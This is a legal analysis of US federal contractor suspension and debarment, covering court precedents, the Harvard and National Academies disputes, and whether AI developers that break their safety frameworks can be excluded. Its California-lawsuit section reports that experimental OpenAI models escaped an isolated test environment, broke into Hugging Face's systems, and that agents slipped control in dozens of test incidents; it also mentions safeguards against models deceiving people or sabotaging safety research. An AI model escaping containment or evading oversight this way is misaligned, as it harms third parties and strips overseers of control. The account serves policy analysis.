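A firm can ask the official who suspended or debarred it to reconsider, but the FAR provides no appeal to a higher official. The GAO does not hear challenges to suspensions or debarments. Firms usually sue in a federal district court under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge set aside a decision that is arbitrary, capricious or contrary to law. If the dispute is tied to a particular purchase, the Court of Federal Claims may hear it.

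Judges generally review only the record the official had, and they do not decide for themselves whether the firm is trustworthy. A firm that wins often gets a new decision from the same agency, which can correct the error and exclude the firm again.

Vague notices are a common reason agencies lose in court. In *Transco Security v. Freeman* (1981), the General Services Administration had suspended a guard company over "billing irregularities" without saying which bills or contracts it meant. The Sixth Circuit held that the charge was too general for the company to prepare a defense. Even when a notice is precise, an agency can lose if it later relies on a ground the notice left out. A district court ruled for the contractor in *Friedler v. General Services Administration* (2017) for that reason. An official who discovers a second lapse during a case should amend the notice and give the firm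 time to answer.

Courts may also overturn a decision when the official refuses fact-finding despite a genuine dispute, or ignores evidence that the firm has reformed. Delay can weaken a decision just as much. In *Lion Raisins v. United States* (2001), the Court of Federal Claims held that the Department of Agriculture had acted arbitrarily in suspending a raisin supplier over falsified inspection certificates. After learning of the allegations, the department had awarded the supplier several contracts, each time finding it to be a responsible contractor.

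Pressure from an official's superiors creates a different problem, because the firm can argue that someone else decided the case before it could respond. Federal News Network's *A dispute involving the National Academies* (September 2026) discusses this problem in a case involving the bodies that advise the government on science. David Robbins of the law firm Jenner & Block said that it "gets complicated when the president weighs in with an apparent conclusion". An official under such pressure should record the evidence and reasoning behind the decision, and keep political leaders' public statements out of it.

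## Whether debarment protects the government or punishes the firm

An official may debar a firm only to protect the government. FAR 9.402(b) permits exclusion "for the Government's protection and not for purposes of punishment", and the Congressional Research Service notes that a court can overturn a debarment if the official's aim was to punish. (Exclusions that Congress writes into statute are different, since Congress intends them as penalties.)

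The rule requires officials to predict a firm's conduct before debarring it. An official who has proved that a firm lied to an agency in 2025 must still decide whether it is likely to lie in 2027. The earlier lie is often the best evidence available, but it is not conclusive. A firm that admits everything can therefore remain eligible, while a firm with a smaller lapse can be debarred because its managers deny that anything went wrong.

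### How courts weigh the past against later reform

In *Roemer v. Hoffmann* (1976), a federal court in Washington sent a debarment back to the Army, which had relied on a criminal conviction without properly considering mitigating evidence. A conviction allowed but did not require the Army to debar. In *Robinson v. Cheney* (1989), the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit explained that a firm must have a chance to "overcome a blemished past" because otherwise nobody could tell a protective debarment from a punitive one.

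In *Silverman v. Department of Defense* (1993), a federal court in California applied the same idea to the official's written reasons. It set aside a debarment because the department had not shown that it seriously weighed the evidence of present responsibility. A decision that lists a firm's reforms and then repeats the original charges could be set aside for the same reason.

But firms lose many of these cases. Courts let officials infer from past acts that a firm is untrustworthy now, without requiring proof of a new offense. In *Shane Meat v. Department of Defense* (1986), the Third Circuit reversed a trial judge who had sided with a debarred meat supplier. An official who considers the firm's reforms and explains why they fall short will usually win, even if the judge would have decided otherwise.

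The treatment of affiliates is hard to reconcile with the doctrine that exclusion protects the government rather than punishes the firm. In *Agility Defense & Government Services v. Department of Defense* (2013), the Eleventh Circuit held that an agency could suspend companies solely because they were affiliates of an indicted contractor. According to Sacilotto, the court called the affiliates' own present responsibility "irrelevant". The companies lost their eligibility without any finding that they were untrustworthy.

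### The argument that exclusion is a punishment

Exclusion can do more damage than a criminal fine to a firm that depends on government work. Sacilotto repeats a common description of it as a "death knell". The FAR itself calls debarment and suspension "sanctions", and it ties the length of a debarment to the seriousness of the cause, much as a judge does when sentencing. If protection were the only aim, the length would depend on how long the firm needed to become trustworthy.

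The firm suffers this without the safeguards of a criminal trial. There is no jury, the agency need only show that misconduct is more likely than not, and the exclusion can begin before the firm has answered. The firm has a right to dispute facts at a hearing, but Sacilotto writes that agencies seldom hold such hearings and that many have no administrative law judges to run them. She warns contractors that they rarely benefit from delay and that disputing whether the agency's concerns are real may not help them. They are much like defendants offered a plea bargain, except that they have no realistic prospect of a hearing if they refuse.

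Critics also suspect that officials respond to publicity. The telephone company WorldCom disclosed an enormous accounting fraud in June 2002 and kept winning federal contracts. GSA proposed to debar it only in July 2003, after competitors and members of Congress complained. By then the company, renamed MCI, had a new chief executive and a court-appointed monitor, so it was probably more trustworthy than a year earlier.

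McAdams and colleagues report that exclusion has become more common under the Trump administration. At the end of 2025, the Small Business Administration suspended nearly 7,000 borrowers in Minnesota for "suspected fraudulent activity". It is hard to see how the agency could have judged whether each borrower was trustworthy.

Courts have rejected the argument that debarring people and also prosecuting them for the same conduct violates the Constitution's protection against double punishment. In *United States v. Bizzell* (1990), the Tenth Circuit accepted that people may feel punished by debarment but called it "rough remedial justice". In *Hudson v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court took a similar view of bans on working in banking. A debarment that passes this constitutional test can still violate the FAR if the official imposed it to punish.

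### The argument that reformed firms escape too easily

Other critics think the doctrine is too lenient. In *FCPA Sanctions: Too Big to Debar?* (2011), the law professor Dru Stevenson and Nicholas Wagoner criticized the government for rarely debarring large companies that had bribed foreign officials. They wanted agencies to use debarment as a deterrent because such companies could absorb the fines.

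The present responsibility test makes that difficult. A large company can pay for a new compliance chief, staff training and an outside monitor within months, then argue that it has reformed. A small firm whose owner committed the offense cannot easily replace the owner. If reform after discovery always restores eligibility, a company also has less reason to reform before anyone finds out. The evidence on whether exclusion deters misconduct in practice is thin.

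Officials and their defenders answer the first complaint by pointing out that the government is a customer. Nobody has a right to a federal contract, they argue, and a buyer who doubts a supplier cannot wait for a jury's verdict. This is a good defense of suspension in an emergency, but a weaker one when an agency has known the facts for a year, as GSA had with WorldCom.

In *A House of Cards Falls* (2012), the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman answered critics who find the system lenient by arguing that punishment is the job of prosecutors and courts. Excluding a firm that has truly reformed reduces competition for government contracts without protecting the government. An administrative agreement can also let the government learn more about the firm than debarment would. Sacilotto notes that the firm's attorney-client privilege does not cover a monitor's findings.

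Tillipman's reply is right about the law, but it depends on officials being able to tell real reform from a well-funded imitation. GSA's handling of MCI suggests one way to tell them apart. The agency still found the company's internal controls inadequate, so it did not treat new management as sufficient. It lifted the proposed debarment in January 2004, after MCI had worked on those controls and signed a three-year agreement that provided for outside oversight.

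### The referral of Harvard

In spring 2025, federal agencies cited antisemitism on campus and demanded oversight of Harvard University's hiring, admissions and student discipline. Harvard's president, Alan Garber, refused, calling the demands "assertions of power, unmoored from the law" (*Harvard Weathers a Year of Turmoil*, Harvard Magazine, 2026). The agencies then froze and terminated research grants.

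On September 3, 2025, Judge Allison Burroughs ruled that federal agencies had retaliated against Harvard for protected speech and skipped the procedures in Title VI, the civil rights law that forbids discrimination by recipients of federal money. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for Federal Defendants-Appellants* (2026), her order also barred agencies from refusing Harvard new grants or contracts in retaliation for its speech, or on grounds of discrimination unless they complied with Title VI.

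Less than four weeks later, on September 29, the civil rights office of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) referred Harvard to the department's suspension and debarment office. HHS (2025) cited its finding that Harvard had shown deliberate indifference toward the harassment of Jewish and Israeli students since October 2023. It separately offered Harvard a hearing before an administrative law judge on whether the university had violated Title VI.

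HHS could cite a real failure by Harvard, which Burroughs herself wrote "was wrong to tolerate hateful behavior for as long as it did". Grant recipients must obey Title VI, so the misconduct was connected to the funding. HHS's argument about Harvard's present responsibility was weaker. Its announcement described debarment as a finding that an organization is not responsible enough "because of the wrongdoing", and did not discuss any changes Harvard had made since. Because the referral followed a failed attempt to cut Harvard's funding, it looked like another way to reach a result the government had already chosen.

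Harvard had not been excluded when it described its legal position to bond investors in spring 2026. It had requested an administrative hearing, and its disclosure listed no decision (Harvard University, 2026). In March 2026, the Justice Department had sued Harvard under Title VI, seeking the return of past grant payments and an order barring the university from certain future contracts. Such an order would have had part of the effect of a debarment.

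A judge dismissed that suit on August 13 because the government lacked evidence of *current* violations, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses DOJ's Antisemitism Case Against Harvard*. The ruling concerned civil rights law and does not bind a debarring official, but such an official would have had to answer nearly the same question.

The following week a former Justice Department lawyer, Haley Van Erem, alleged that officials had decided the outcome of the university investigations in advance. According to her account in The Harvard Crimson's *Whistleblower Says Trump Officials 'Predetermined' Conclusions in Harvard Antisemitism Probe* (2026), they sought sweeping penalties before investigators had established any violation. Harvard will almost certainly cite her allegations if a debarment case reaches court.

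The government's appeal against Burroughs's ruling reached the First Circuit on October 5. The Harvard Crimson's *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer told a skeptical panel that the grant terminations were a contract dispute for the Court of Federal Claims. The government's brief also argues that Burroughs's reading of Title VI gives civil rights violators more protection than other contractors have.

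### Political pressure and a usable record

HHS had earlier used the same grants rules against EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit that had passed federal money to a coronavirus laboratory in Wuhan. That case was political too, and a House subcommittee had called for the group's debarment. But the case papers, from HHS (2025), show a conventional process. HHS suspended EcoHealth and proposed its debarment in May 2024, received more information from the National Institutes of Health in October, and amended its notice in December. It argued throughout that the group lacked present responsibility. EcoHealth dismissed its president on January 6, 2025, but 11 days later HHS still debarred the group for five years.

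In July 2026 President Trump ordered officials to consider suspending or debarring the National Academies, which advise the government on science. He posted the order on social media days after the Academies released a report on climate science, according to *Trump Proposes Defunding National Academies* (Zhang, 2026). The Nebraska Attorney General made a more careful case for exclusion in a letter, alleging that undisclosed conflicts of interest in one chapter of a manual had violated the terms of a federal grant and that the Academies were still publishing the chapter online.

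Whatever the merits of that complaint, it has the right form, because it concerns a grant and conduct that has not stopped, but the president's post lets the Academies allege prejudgment. The defense lawyers Callen and Robbins (2026) used the case in *In Law360, Trump Debarment Threat Calls for Targeted Defense Plan* to explain how the target of a presidential threat should start building its record.

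### A developer that has changed its safety leadership

Suppose an AI developer releases a model without the safeguards it promised in its safety framework. When the press finds out, the developer dismisses its head of safety, hires a successor and invites an outside auditor to examine its testing. Suppose also that the breach is a valid cause for debarment, though that is open to doubt.

The official cannot debar the developer for the breach alone and has to judge how much the changes matter. The dismissal counts in the developer's favor only if the person dismissed was responsible for the breach. If the chief executive overruled the head of safety's objection to the release, and the developer then dismissed the head of safety and kept the chief executive, the official has reason to trust the developer less. The official should find out who approved the release and whether that person could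 approve another one over the new head of safety's objection.

An audit is far more useful to the official if the auditor sees the raw test records and reports directly to the agency than if the auditor works for the developer's lawyers and the developer can withhold the report. Frontier developers often release new models within months, so the official may soon be able to check whether the new team ran the promised tests on the next model and delayed its release if it failed them.

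If the answers are good, the official should probably offer an administrative agreement instead of closing the case. A developer can end a voluntary audit as soon as public attention moves on, but it could not simply drop one that an agreement required. If a developer praises its auditor in public but refuses to make the audit binding, that refusal is evidence about its present responsibility.

Debarment would still be defensible if the executives who ordered the release kept their power, or if this was the developer's second such breach. It would be hard to defend if the official accepted that the reforms worked but debarred the developer anyway to warn its competitors. The terms of any agreement should be about how the developer tests and releases its models. If the agency used the threat of exclusion to demand changes to the political views its chatbot expresses, the developer could make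 the same argument Harvard did.

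## Whether breaking a safety framework is a ground for debarment

No cause for debarment in the FAR mentions AI safety, so an official who wants to debar a developer for breaking its safety framework has to use a cause written for something else. The best choice depends on what, if anything, made the framework binding. If the framework was part of a federal contract, the breach falls under a listed cause. If state law required the developer to follow it, a court judgment may supply one. If the developer lied about its safety work, the lie is usually a better ground than the breach. If the framework was voluntary and the developer departed from it openly, only the catch-all cause is left, and it probably does not cover the breach.

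### A framework written into a contract

An official may debar a firm for violating a government contract if the violation is "so serious as to justify debarment". *Subpart 9.4* gives the examples of a willful failure to perform and a history of poor performance. This ground also covers subcontracts, so it can apply to a developer that supplies an agency through a cloud provider, as long as the subcontract contains the promise the developer broke.

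One late test report would not justify debarment, but it would probably be justified if an executive ordered staff to deliver a model to an agency without a safeguard that the contract required, and they did so.

The agency first has to put the framework into the contract. The contract should name a dated version of the framework, list the models it covers and give the agency access to the test records. If the contract refers only to the developer's "current" framework, the developer can change its obligations by posting a new document on its website.

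GSA's new AI clause is the closest thing to a standard safety term. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that GSA adopted the clause as a deviation from its acquisition regulation, effective October 19, 2026, and that contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. It applies when the government buys AI, but generally not when a contractor only uses AI internally.

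The clause requires a contractor to tell the government within seven calendar days about any material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails or behavioral constraints, increases its bias or degrades its performance. The government may run automated assessments of the model, including for safety, and may suspend its use at any time. That kind of suspension applies to the product and does not exclude the firm from government contracts.

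But none of the duties that Will describes requires a developer to follow its safety framework. The notice duty covers changes to a model, so a developer could skip a promised test without breaching it. A developer could also weaken its guardrails and still comply by telling the agency six days later. If a developer removed a safeguard from a model in federal use and deliberately did not tell the agency, however, an official could cite a willful failure to perform.

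The clause might not bind the developer if the agency buys through a reseller. The reseller is responsible for complying, and it must pass the terms on only to subcontractors that handle government data.

### A framework that state law makes binding

Under California's SB 53 (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*), a large developer that fails to comply with its own safety framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same penalty applies if it fails to publish a required document or report certain incidents, or makes a prohibited false statement. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty.

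SB 53 frameworks must cover the security of unreleased models and the developer's internal use of its models, as well as released products, according to Latham & Watkins' *California assumes role as lead US regulator of AI*.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows a similar model, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Its requirements are due to take effect on January 1, 2027, so for now an official can rely only on California's law.

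A court order to pay an SB 53 penalty would be a civil judgment, since the FAR's definition covers judgments from any court with jurisdiction, including a state court. But the judgment must also be for an offense on the FAR's list of grounds for debarment. Breaking a safety framework is not listed, so the debarring official would have to cite the entry for other offenses that show a lack of business honesty or integrity and directly affect whether the government can trust the contractor now.

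The developer could object that "offense" means a crime. The official could reply that the same provision covers civil judgments, so the word must include some civil wrongs. A harder objection is that a developer can break its framework through confusion, without dishonesty. A judgment that executives released a model knowing that nobody had run a required test shows a lack of integrity, but a judgment that a team ran the test two weeks late shows only poor organization.

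SB 53 does not stop a federal official from considering the same facts before California sues. Without a judgment, though, the official would have to use the catch-all ground and decide what a new state law means before the state's courts had. It would usually be wiser to ask the developer for its records and wait.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

An early dispute under SB 53 shows how hard it can be to establish that a developer broke its framework. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required special safeguards at that level against misaligned behavior, such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model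 without them.

OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards were needed only for a model that had both high cyber risk and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI had explained this interpretation in the model's safety report. It judged from indirect tests and internal experts' opinions that the model lacked such autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this.

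Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

The group's last point is its strongest. A company that explains what its safety rule means in the same report that announces a release is judging its own compliance. But this does not prove bad faith, and an official would need evidence of something close to it. The most useful evidence would be internal records showing when OpenAI's safety staff adopted the narrower reading. If they applied it before they knew the model's test results, the company drafted its rule badly but followed it as intended. If they adopted it only after the model crossed the threshold,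 the official would have reason to doubt the company's word.

California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The public evidence showed a dispute about wording, which would not have given a debarring official cause for debarment.

### When a developer misdescribes its safety work

Agencies can act on lies more easily than on broken promises because the FAR already lists dishonesty as a cause for exclusion. If a developer falsely tells an agency that an outside laboratory tested its model, an official can suspend the developer on adequate evidence of "making false statements", without waiting for a court ruling.

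Debarment on that ground requires a conviction or civil judgment. Without one, the official can cite a contract violation if the contract required the statement to be accurate, or else use the catch-all. The catch-all fits well because lying to an agency about a product gives the government a direct reason not to trust the firm.

The FAR does not limit this cause for debarment to statements made to the government, so a court judgment that a developer lied to the public could also count. SB 53 forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their frameworks, except statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

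A judgment under a state's consumer protection law would not qualify as "unfair trade practices," which the FAR lists as a separate cause for debarment. The FAR defines that term as certain violations of import law, export controls and foreign-content certifications.

A developer can also lose a consumer case without having lied. In 2026 Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT on ten counts, including negligence, product liability, public nuisance and one count of fraudulent misrepresentation (The Next Web, *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*). If Florida won on the fraud count, a federal official would have strong evidence of dishonesty, but a win on negligence alone would show only carelessness.

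### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. In July, experimental OpenAI models had escaped from an isolated testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight, broke its own internal policies, and misled customers and the public about its safeguards.

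Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27.

The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a Civil Code provision on public nuisance, but not SB 53. The state could still argue under the Unfair Competition Law that OpenAI violated SB 53, because an "unlawful" practice can include a breach of another statute. The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant under the Unfair Competition Law, along with restitution, the surrender of profits and court orders to change OpenAI's practices.

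The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the July incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, which may explain the choice. However, a developer can owe a penalty for breaking its framework even without a reportable incident. Whether OpenAI owes one would depend on what its framework promised about internal testing. The "internal policies" in the complaint may be separate from the framework.

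In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said California's suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. Pusateri said that since July OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions, and that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general.

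The state disputes that. It alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. A debarring official would have to look into this, because cooperation with investigators is one of the factors the official must weigh. A lawful argument over the scope of a subpoena should not count as obstruction.

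OpenAI's claim that other developers have the same problem has some support. Johnson (2026) notes in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that evaluators such as METR have told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems, or on written instructions, to control models during tests. A weakness common to the industry does not make OpenAI a responsible contractor, but an official who excluded only OpenAI would have to explain why its competitors were still fit to hold contracts.

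Debarring OpenAI on the strength of this suit would be premature. The state makes its allegations on "information and belief", and the FAR does not give a civil complaint the automatic weight of an indictment. OpenAI has admitted the escape and the break-in, so the official would not have to prove those. The main open question is whether OpenAI knew that its public assurances were false. The official could send a pre-notice letter asking what warnings OpenAI's staff received before July and whether the people who ran those tests also control the models that agencies use.

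If the official suspended OpenAI, California's suit would not extend the suspension past the usual limit, because the federal government is not a party to the suit.

Even if California wins, the ruling might not supply a cause for debarment. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a practice can be "fraudulent" if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company didn't intend to deceive anyone. A nuisance ruling would concern danger rather than honesty. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Bonta compared AI to a car or a toy that needs proper safeguards. An official would need to read the court's findings to see whether OpenAI had lied or only been careless.

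The case may also settle. A settlement that creates liability can count as a civil judgment, so OpenAI's lawyers would have good reason to keep liability out of the terms.

### A purely voluntary framework

If there is no contract term, judgment or false statement, the debarring official can rely only on the catch-all ground. The FAR does not define how "serious or compelling" a cause must be to meet it.

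There is a reasonable argument for using the catch-all. It has no limit on subject matter, and officials are supposed to consider potential harm. A developer that ignores its own finding that a model could help someone make a biological weapon may have created a much greater danger than a contractor that pads its invoices. Its disregard for its own safety rules is also evidence of how it would treat an agency's rules.

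The developer would answer that the listed causes mostly involve crime, dishonesty or failures to perform for the government. Courts often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list by looking at the items before it, and a broken promise to the public does not much resemble them. The developer could add that it had no warning that it might lose every federal contract over a voluntary document.

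A developer facing debarment could cite BP's case in its defense. The Environmental Protection Agency suspended BP over the Deepwater Horizon disaster in November 2012, more than two years after the explosion killed 11 people and about two weeks after the company agreed to plead guilty to manslaughter and obstructing Congress. If the agency waited for a plea agreement after a disaster on that scale, an official would struggle to justify debarring a developer for a breach of its safety framework that has harmed nobody and broken no law.

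A developer has a stronger argument against debarment when it has been open about breaking its framework. If it announces that it will release a model without a promised safeguard and explains why, it may be reckless, but agencies can refuse the product or negotiate stricter terms.

The catch-all becomes more defensible if executives hid the missing safeguard while selling the same model to agencies. The notice should then give the release date, the test result that triggered the promise, the missing safeguard, the executives who knew about it and the agencies that received the model. "The company disregarded its safety commitments" would be too vague.

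### Ranking the evidence

An official will usually hear about a safety lapse from a news story or an advocacy group, long before a court rules on it. The table ranks the evidence from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | Example | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction or civil judgment for dishonesty | A court finds that a developer lied about its tests | Debarment, with no need to prove the facts again |
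| Settlement that creates liability | A developer accepts liability for misleading customers | Usually the same, depending on the terms |
| Official finding | A state agency determines that a developer broke the law | Suspension, and strong evidence for debarment |
| The developer's records or admissions | OpenAI's report on the July incident | Proof of the facts admitted, but not necessarily of a cause |
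| Government complaint | California's suit against OpenAI | A pre-notice letter, or suspension if other evidence supports it |
| Subpoena or official demand | The attorney general's subpoena to OpenAI | A request for information |
| Private allegation | The Midas Project's claim about GPT-5.3-Codex | A reason to investigate |

A document's source matters less than what it proves. An internal message in which an executive approves a release despite a missing safeguard may be stronger evidence than a long government complaint.

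Officials are most likely to overreach on the items in the middle of the table. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a formal step in an investigation, but a subpoena shows only that the state wants information. The same is true of the joint demand to OpenAI from 15 states described in the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, and the same allegation from 15 offices is not 15 separate pieces of evidence.

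Officials need to be at least as cautious with private lawsuits. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits accuse Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of having no realistic plan to prevent harm from their AI systems. An official can't debar a firm on that accusation, but can directly check the company statements and the reports of particular incidents that the complaint cites, including some incidents involving Anthropic's models.

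### Vague, changing and smaller promises

Many framework commitments are too vague for anyone to prove a breach. When OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk, it largely decides what is sufficient. An official should concentrate on commitments where it is clear whether the developer complied, such as running a named test or getting a committee's approval before release. Vague wording is less of a problem in a contract, because courts often interpret an unclear term against the party that wrote it.

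Developers can also amend their frameworks. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 sets a low minimum standard, under which a company chooses its own safety plan and has to be honest about it, "changing it as needed, but not violating or lying about it". Under the law, a developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. That seems to let a developer relax a rule, release a model and publish the change a few weeks later.

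The official should therefore ask for the version of the safety framework in force on the release date and for proof of when the developer adopted it. It also matters when a developer changed its rules and whether it made them stricter or looser. The Next Web reports that OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules because its agents escaped. Stricter rules after an accident are evidence of reform. If a developer loosens its rules just before a release, that suggests it changed them to suit the model.

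The most serious objection is that developers will promise less. If two companies release equally dangerous models without outside testing, only the one that had promised such testing risks debarment. Punishing only broken promises therefore gives every developer a reason to delete its most specific commitments. SB 53 limits this by requiring a framework, but it leaves much of the content to the developer.

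Agencies can reduce the problem by putting the same safety terms in every developer's contract, because a company would then gain nothing from writing a weak framework. Contracting officers can also treat a weak framework as a sign of poor controls when they assess a company before awarding a contract. A higher legal minimum would have a similar effect, and OpenAI has asked California to toughen SB 53.

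When no common standard applies, officials should generally reserve debarment for developers that hid or lied about a breach. A developer can then make ambitious promises without risking its federal business over an honest failure. It might still publish less about its testing, because that would leave fewer false statements for anyone to find.

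## Making contractors report their own safety lapses

Procurement officials cannot act on a safety lapse that nobody reports, and they had the same problem with fraud. Since 2008 the FAR has required contractors to report some of their own misconduct, and a firm can be debarred solely because its managers knowingly failed to do so. The rule covers crimes, false claims and overpayments, so it misses many safety lapses, but agencies could apply the same reporting duty and penalty to AI safety lapses.

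### How disclosure became mandatory

The Defense Department started a voluntary disclosure program in July 1986, after a presidential commission concluded that contractors had a duty to report misconduct they discovered. A firm that came forward got time to investigate itself, and prosecutors took its candor into account. Miller (2012), in *The Federal Acquisition Regulation Mandatory Disclosure Rule Program*, reports that disclosures peaked at 58 in one year soon after the program began and had fallen to fewer than 10 a year by 2008.

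The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, also received few voluntary reports. In 2004 it drafted a contract clause requiring firms to report possible violations of federal law. Its internal watchdog, the inspector general, said that firms then reported more often and earlier. Some contractors disagreed, and one critic complained that investigators had used the clause to pursue employees who left work early.

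In May 2007 the Justice Department asked for a similar rule covering all contractors. The first draft exempted commercial products and overseas work. After a public outcry, Congress ended both exemptions in June 2008 through the Close the Contractor Fraud Loophole Act. The final rule took effect that December. If Congress had kept the exemption for commercial products, most purchases of frontier models would have been exempt.

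### What contractors must report

The clause, *52.203-13 Contractor Code of Business Ethics and Conduct* (2021), goes into contracts that last at least 120 days and are worth more than a set amount, originally $5 million and since raised for inflation. A contractor must report in writing when it has "credible evidence" that one of its principals, employees, agents or subcontractors committed a federal crime involving fraud, bribery, conflicts of interest or illegal gratuities in connection with the contract. It must also report violations of the civil False Claims Act, which penalizes knowingly false claims for government money.

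The firm sends its report to the agency's inspector general, with a copy to the contracting officer. If several agencies order through one contract, the firm must notify the inspectors general of both the ordering agency and the agency responsible for the contract.

In the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation; FAR Case 2007-006, Contractor Business Ethics Compliance Program* (2008), the two councils that wrote the rule replaced their proposed trigger for disclosure, "reasonable grounds to believe", with "credible evidence" so that firms would have time to check an allegation before reporting it. They required "timely" disclosure and rejected a 30-day deadline, partly because it was unclear when the 30 days would begin.

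The clause also requires a written code of conduct within 30 days of the award. Within 90 days, a firm must set up an ethics program with training, audits, discipline for misconduct and a hotline that allows anonymous or confidential reports. Small businesses and sellers of commercial products do not need the ethics program. An AI developer selling a commercial model must still report fraud it knows about, but it does not need the hotline through which its managers might learn of the fraud.

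Failure to disclose became its own cause for suspension or debarment. This cause applies when a principal knowingly fails to report credible evidence of a listed crime, a False Claims Act violation or a significant overpayment. The duty to report lasts until three years after final payment and applies even if the contract lacks the clause. "Principal" covers owners, directors, officers and senior managers, and the councils said the term could include compliance officers. They refused to cover what a principal should have known but did not.

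In June 2026 the FAR Council proposed revisions to Part 3, which contains the instructions for using the clause, according to the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Friday Flash* (2026). The 2008 act requires contractors to report crimes and overpayments, but as commenters pointed out at the time, it does not require them to report False Claims Act violations or send reports to inspectors general, and it does not make failure to report a cause for debarment. The council could probably remove those three rules without Congress.

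### How many firms reported, and what happened to them

The Defense Department's inspector general received 56 disclosures in about eight months, according to Government Executive's *Contractor reports of violations flowing into Defense IG's office* (2009). Most ended in administrative fixes such as billing adjustments, and the office sent fewer than 10 to investigators. Defense contractors returned more than $200 million in the rule's first decade, according to Capaccio's *Defense Contractors Return $200 Million in Self-Reporting Waste*. A fact sheet from the inspector general (2026) lists 410 disclosures without giving the period they cover.

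GSA received 59 disclosures between December 2008 and May 2012. Miller, then the agency's inspector general, wrote that none had led to a referral for suspension or debarment and only one had gone to the Justice Department for litigation. One firm that made a disclosure was suspended, but in connection with an indictment on related facts. In the six months to March 2026, GSA received five new disclosures, including one about cybersecurity (GSA OIG's *Semiannual Report to the Congress*, 2026).

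GSA's early record suggests that firms rarely lose their eligibility by reporting themselves. Reporting may not be what protected them, because most described their conduct as overbilling, which might not have led to exclusion anyway. Outsiders cannot easily check whether reporting helped, because the disclosures are not public and there is no central database, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Crowell & Moring Partner David Robbins on Procurement Fraud Mandatory Disclosure*.

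Disclosure can still be expensive. The defense firm Sierra Nevada came forward in 2012 and later identified $6 million in potential overpayments. In 2017, after federal investigations, it paid $14.7 million to settle False Claims Act allegations.

### What the 2008 rule covers in AI, and what it misses

Larkfield AI, the fictional developer in the earlier example, sent an agency reports of two tests it never ran. Suppose a vice president discovers this after Larkfield has billed for the work. The company then has credible evidence of fraud and must report it. If the vice president knowingly keeps quiet, the debarring official can cite the silence as well as the false reports.

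Cybersecurity cases show how this could work for safety promises. The Defense Department's inspector general (2026) lists two False Claims Act settlements from 2025. Raytheon companies and Nightwing agreed to pay $8.4 million over alleged failures to meet cybersecurity requirements in federal contracts. A California defense contractor and a private equity firm agreed to pay $1.75 million in a case involving voluntarily disclosed violations.

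Now suppose Larkfield ran every test and honestly reported that its model had passed. Two months later, its engineers find that a bug in the scoring software hid the model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The agency is using a far more dangerous model than it thought, but nobody lied, so the 2008 rule does not require Larkfield to report the bug. GSA's new AI clause might not require it either, because that clause covers changes that weaken a model's guardrails, and this model has not changed.

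Larkfield's legal position gets worse if it hides the bug and keeps billing the government. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a claim for payment can be fraudulent if it describes the goods or services but misleadingly omits a violation of an important requirement. The government could use this ruling against Larkfield only if the contract made the test results important enough.

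An engineer at Larkfield could still report the bug to the inspector general, even though the company itself may keep it secret. Federal law protects contractors' employees from reprisal when they report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

### California's incident reports

SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" even if nobody did anything wrong. They have 15 days after discovering an incident to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A developer that fails to report can face the civil penalties described earlier.

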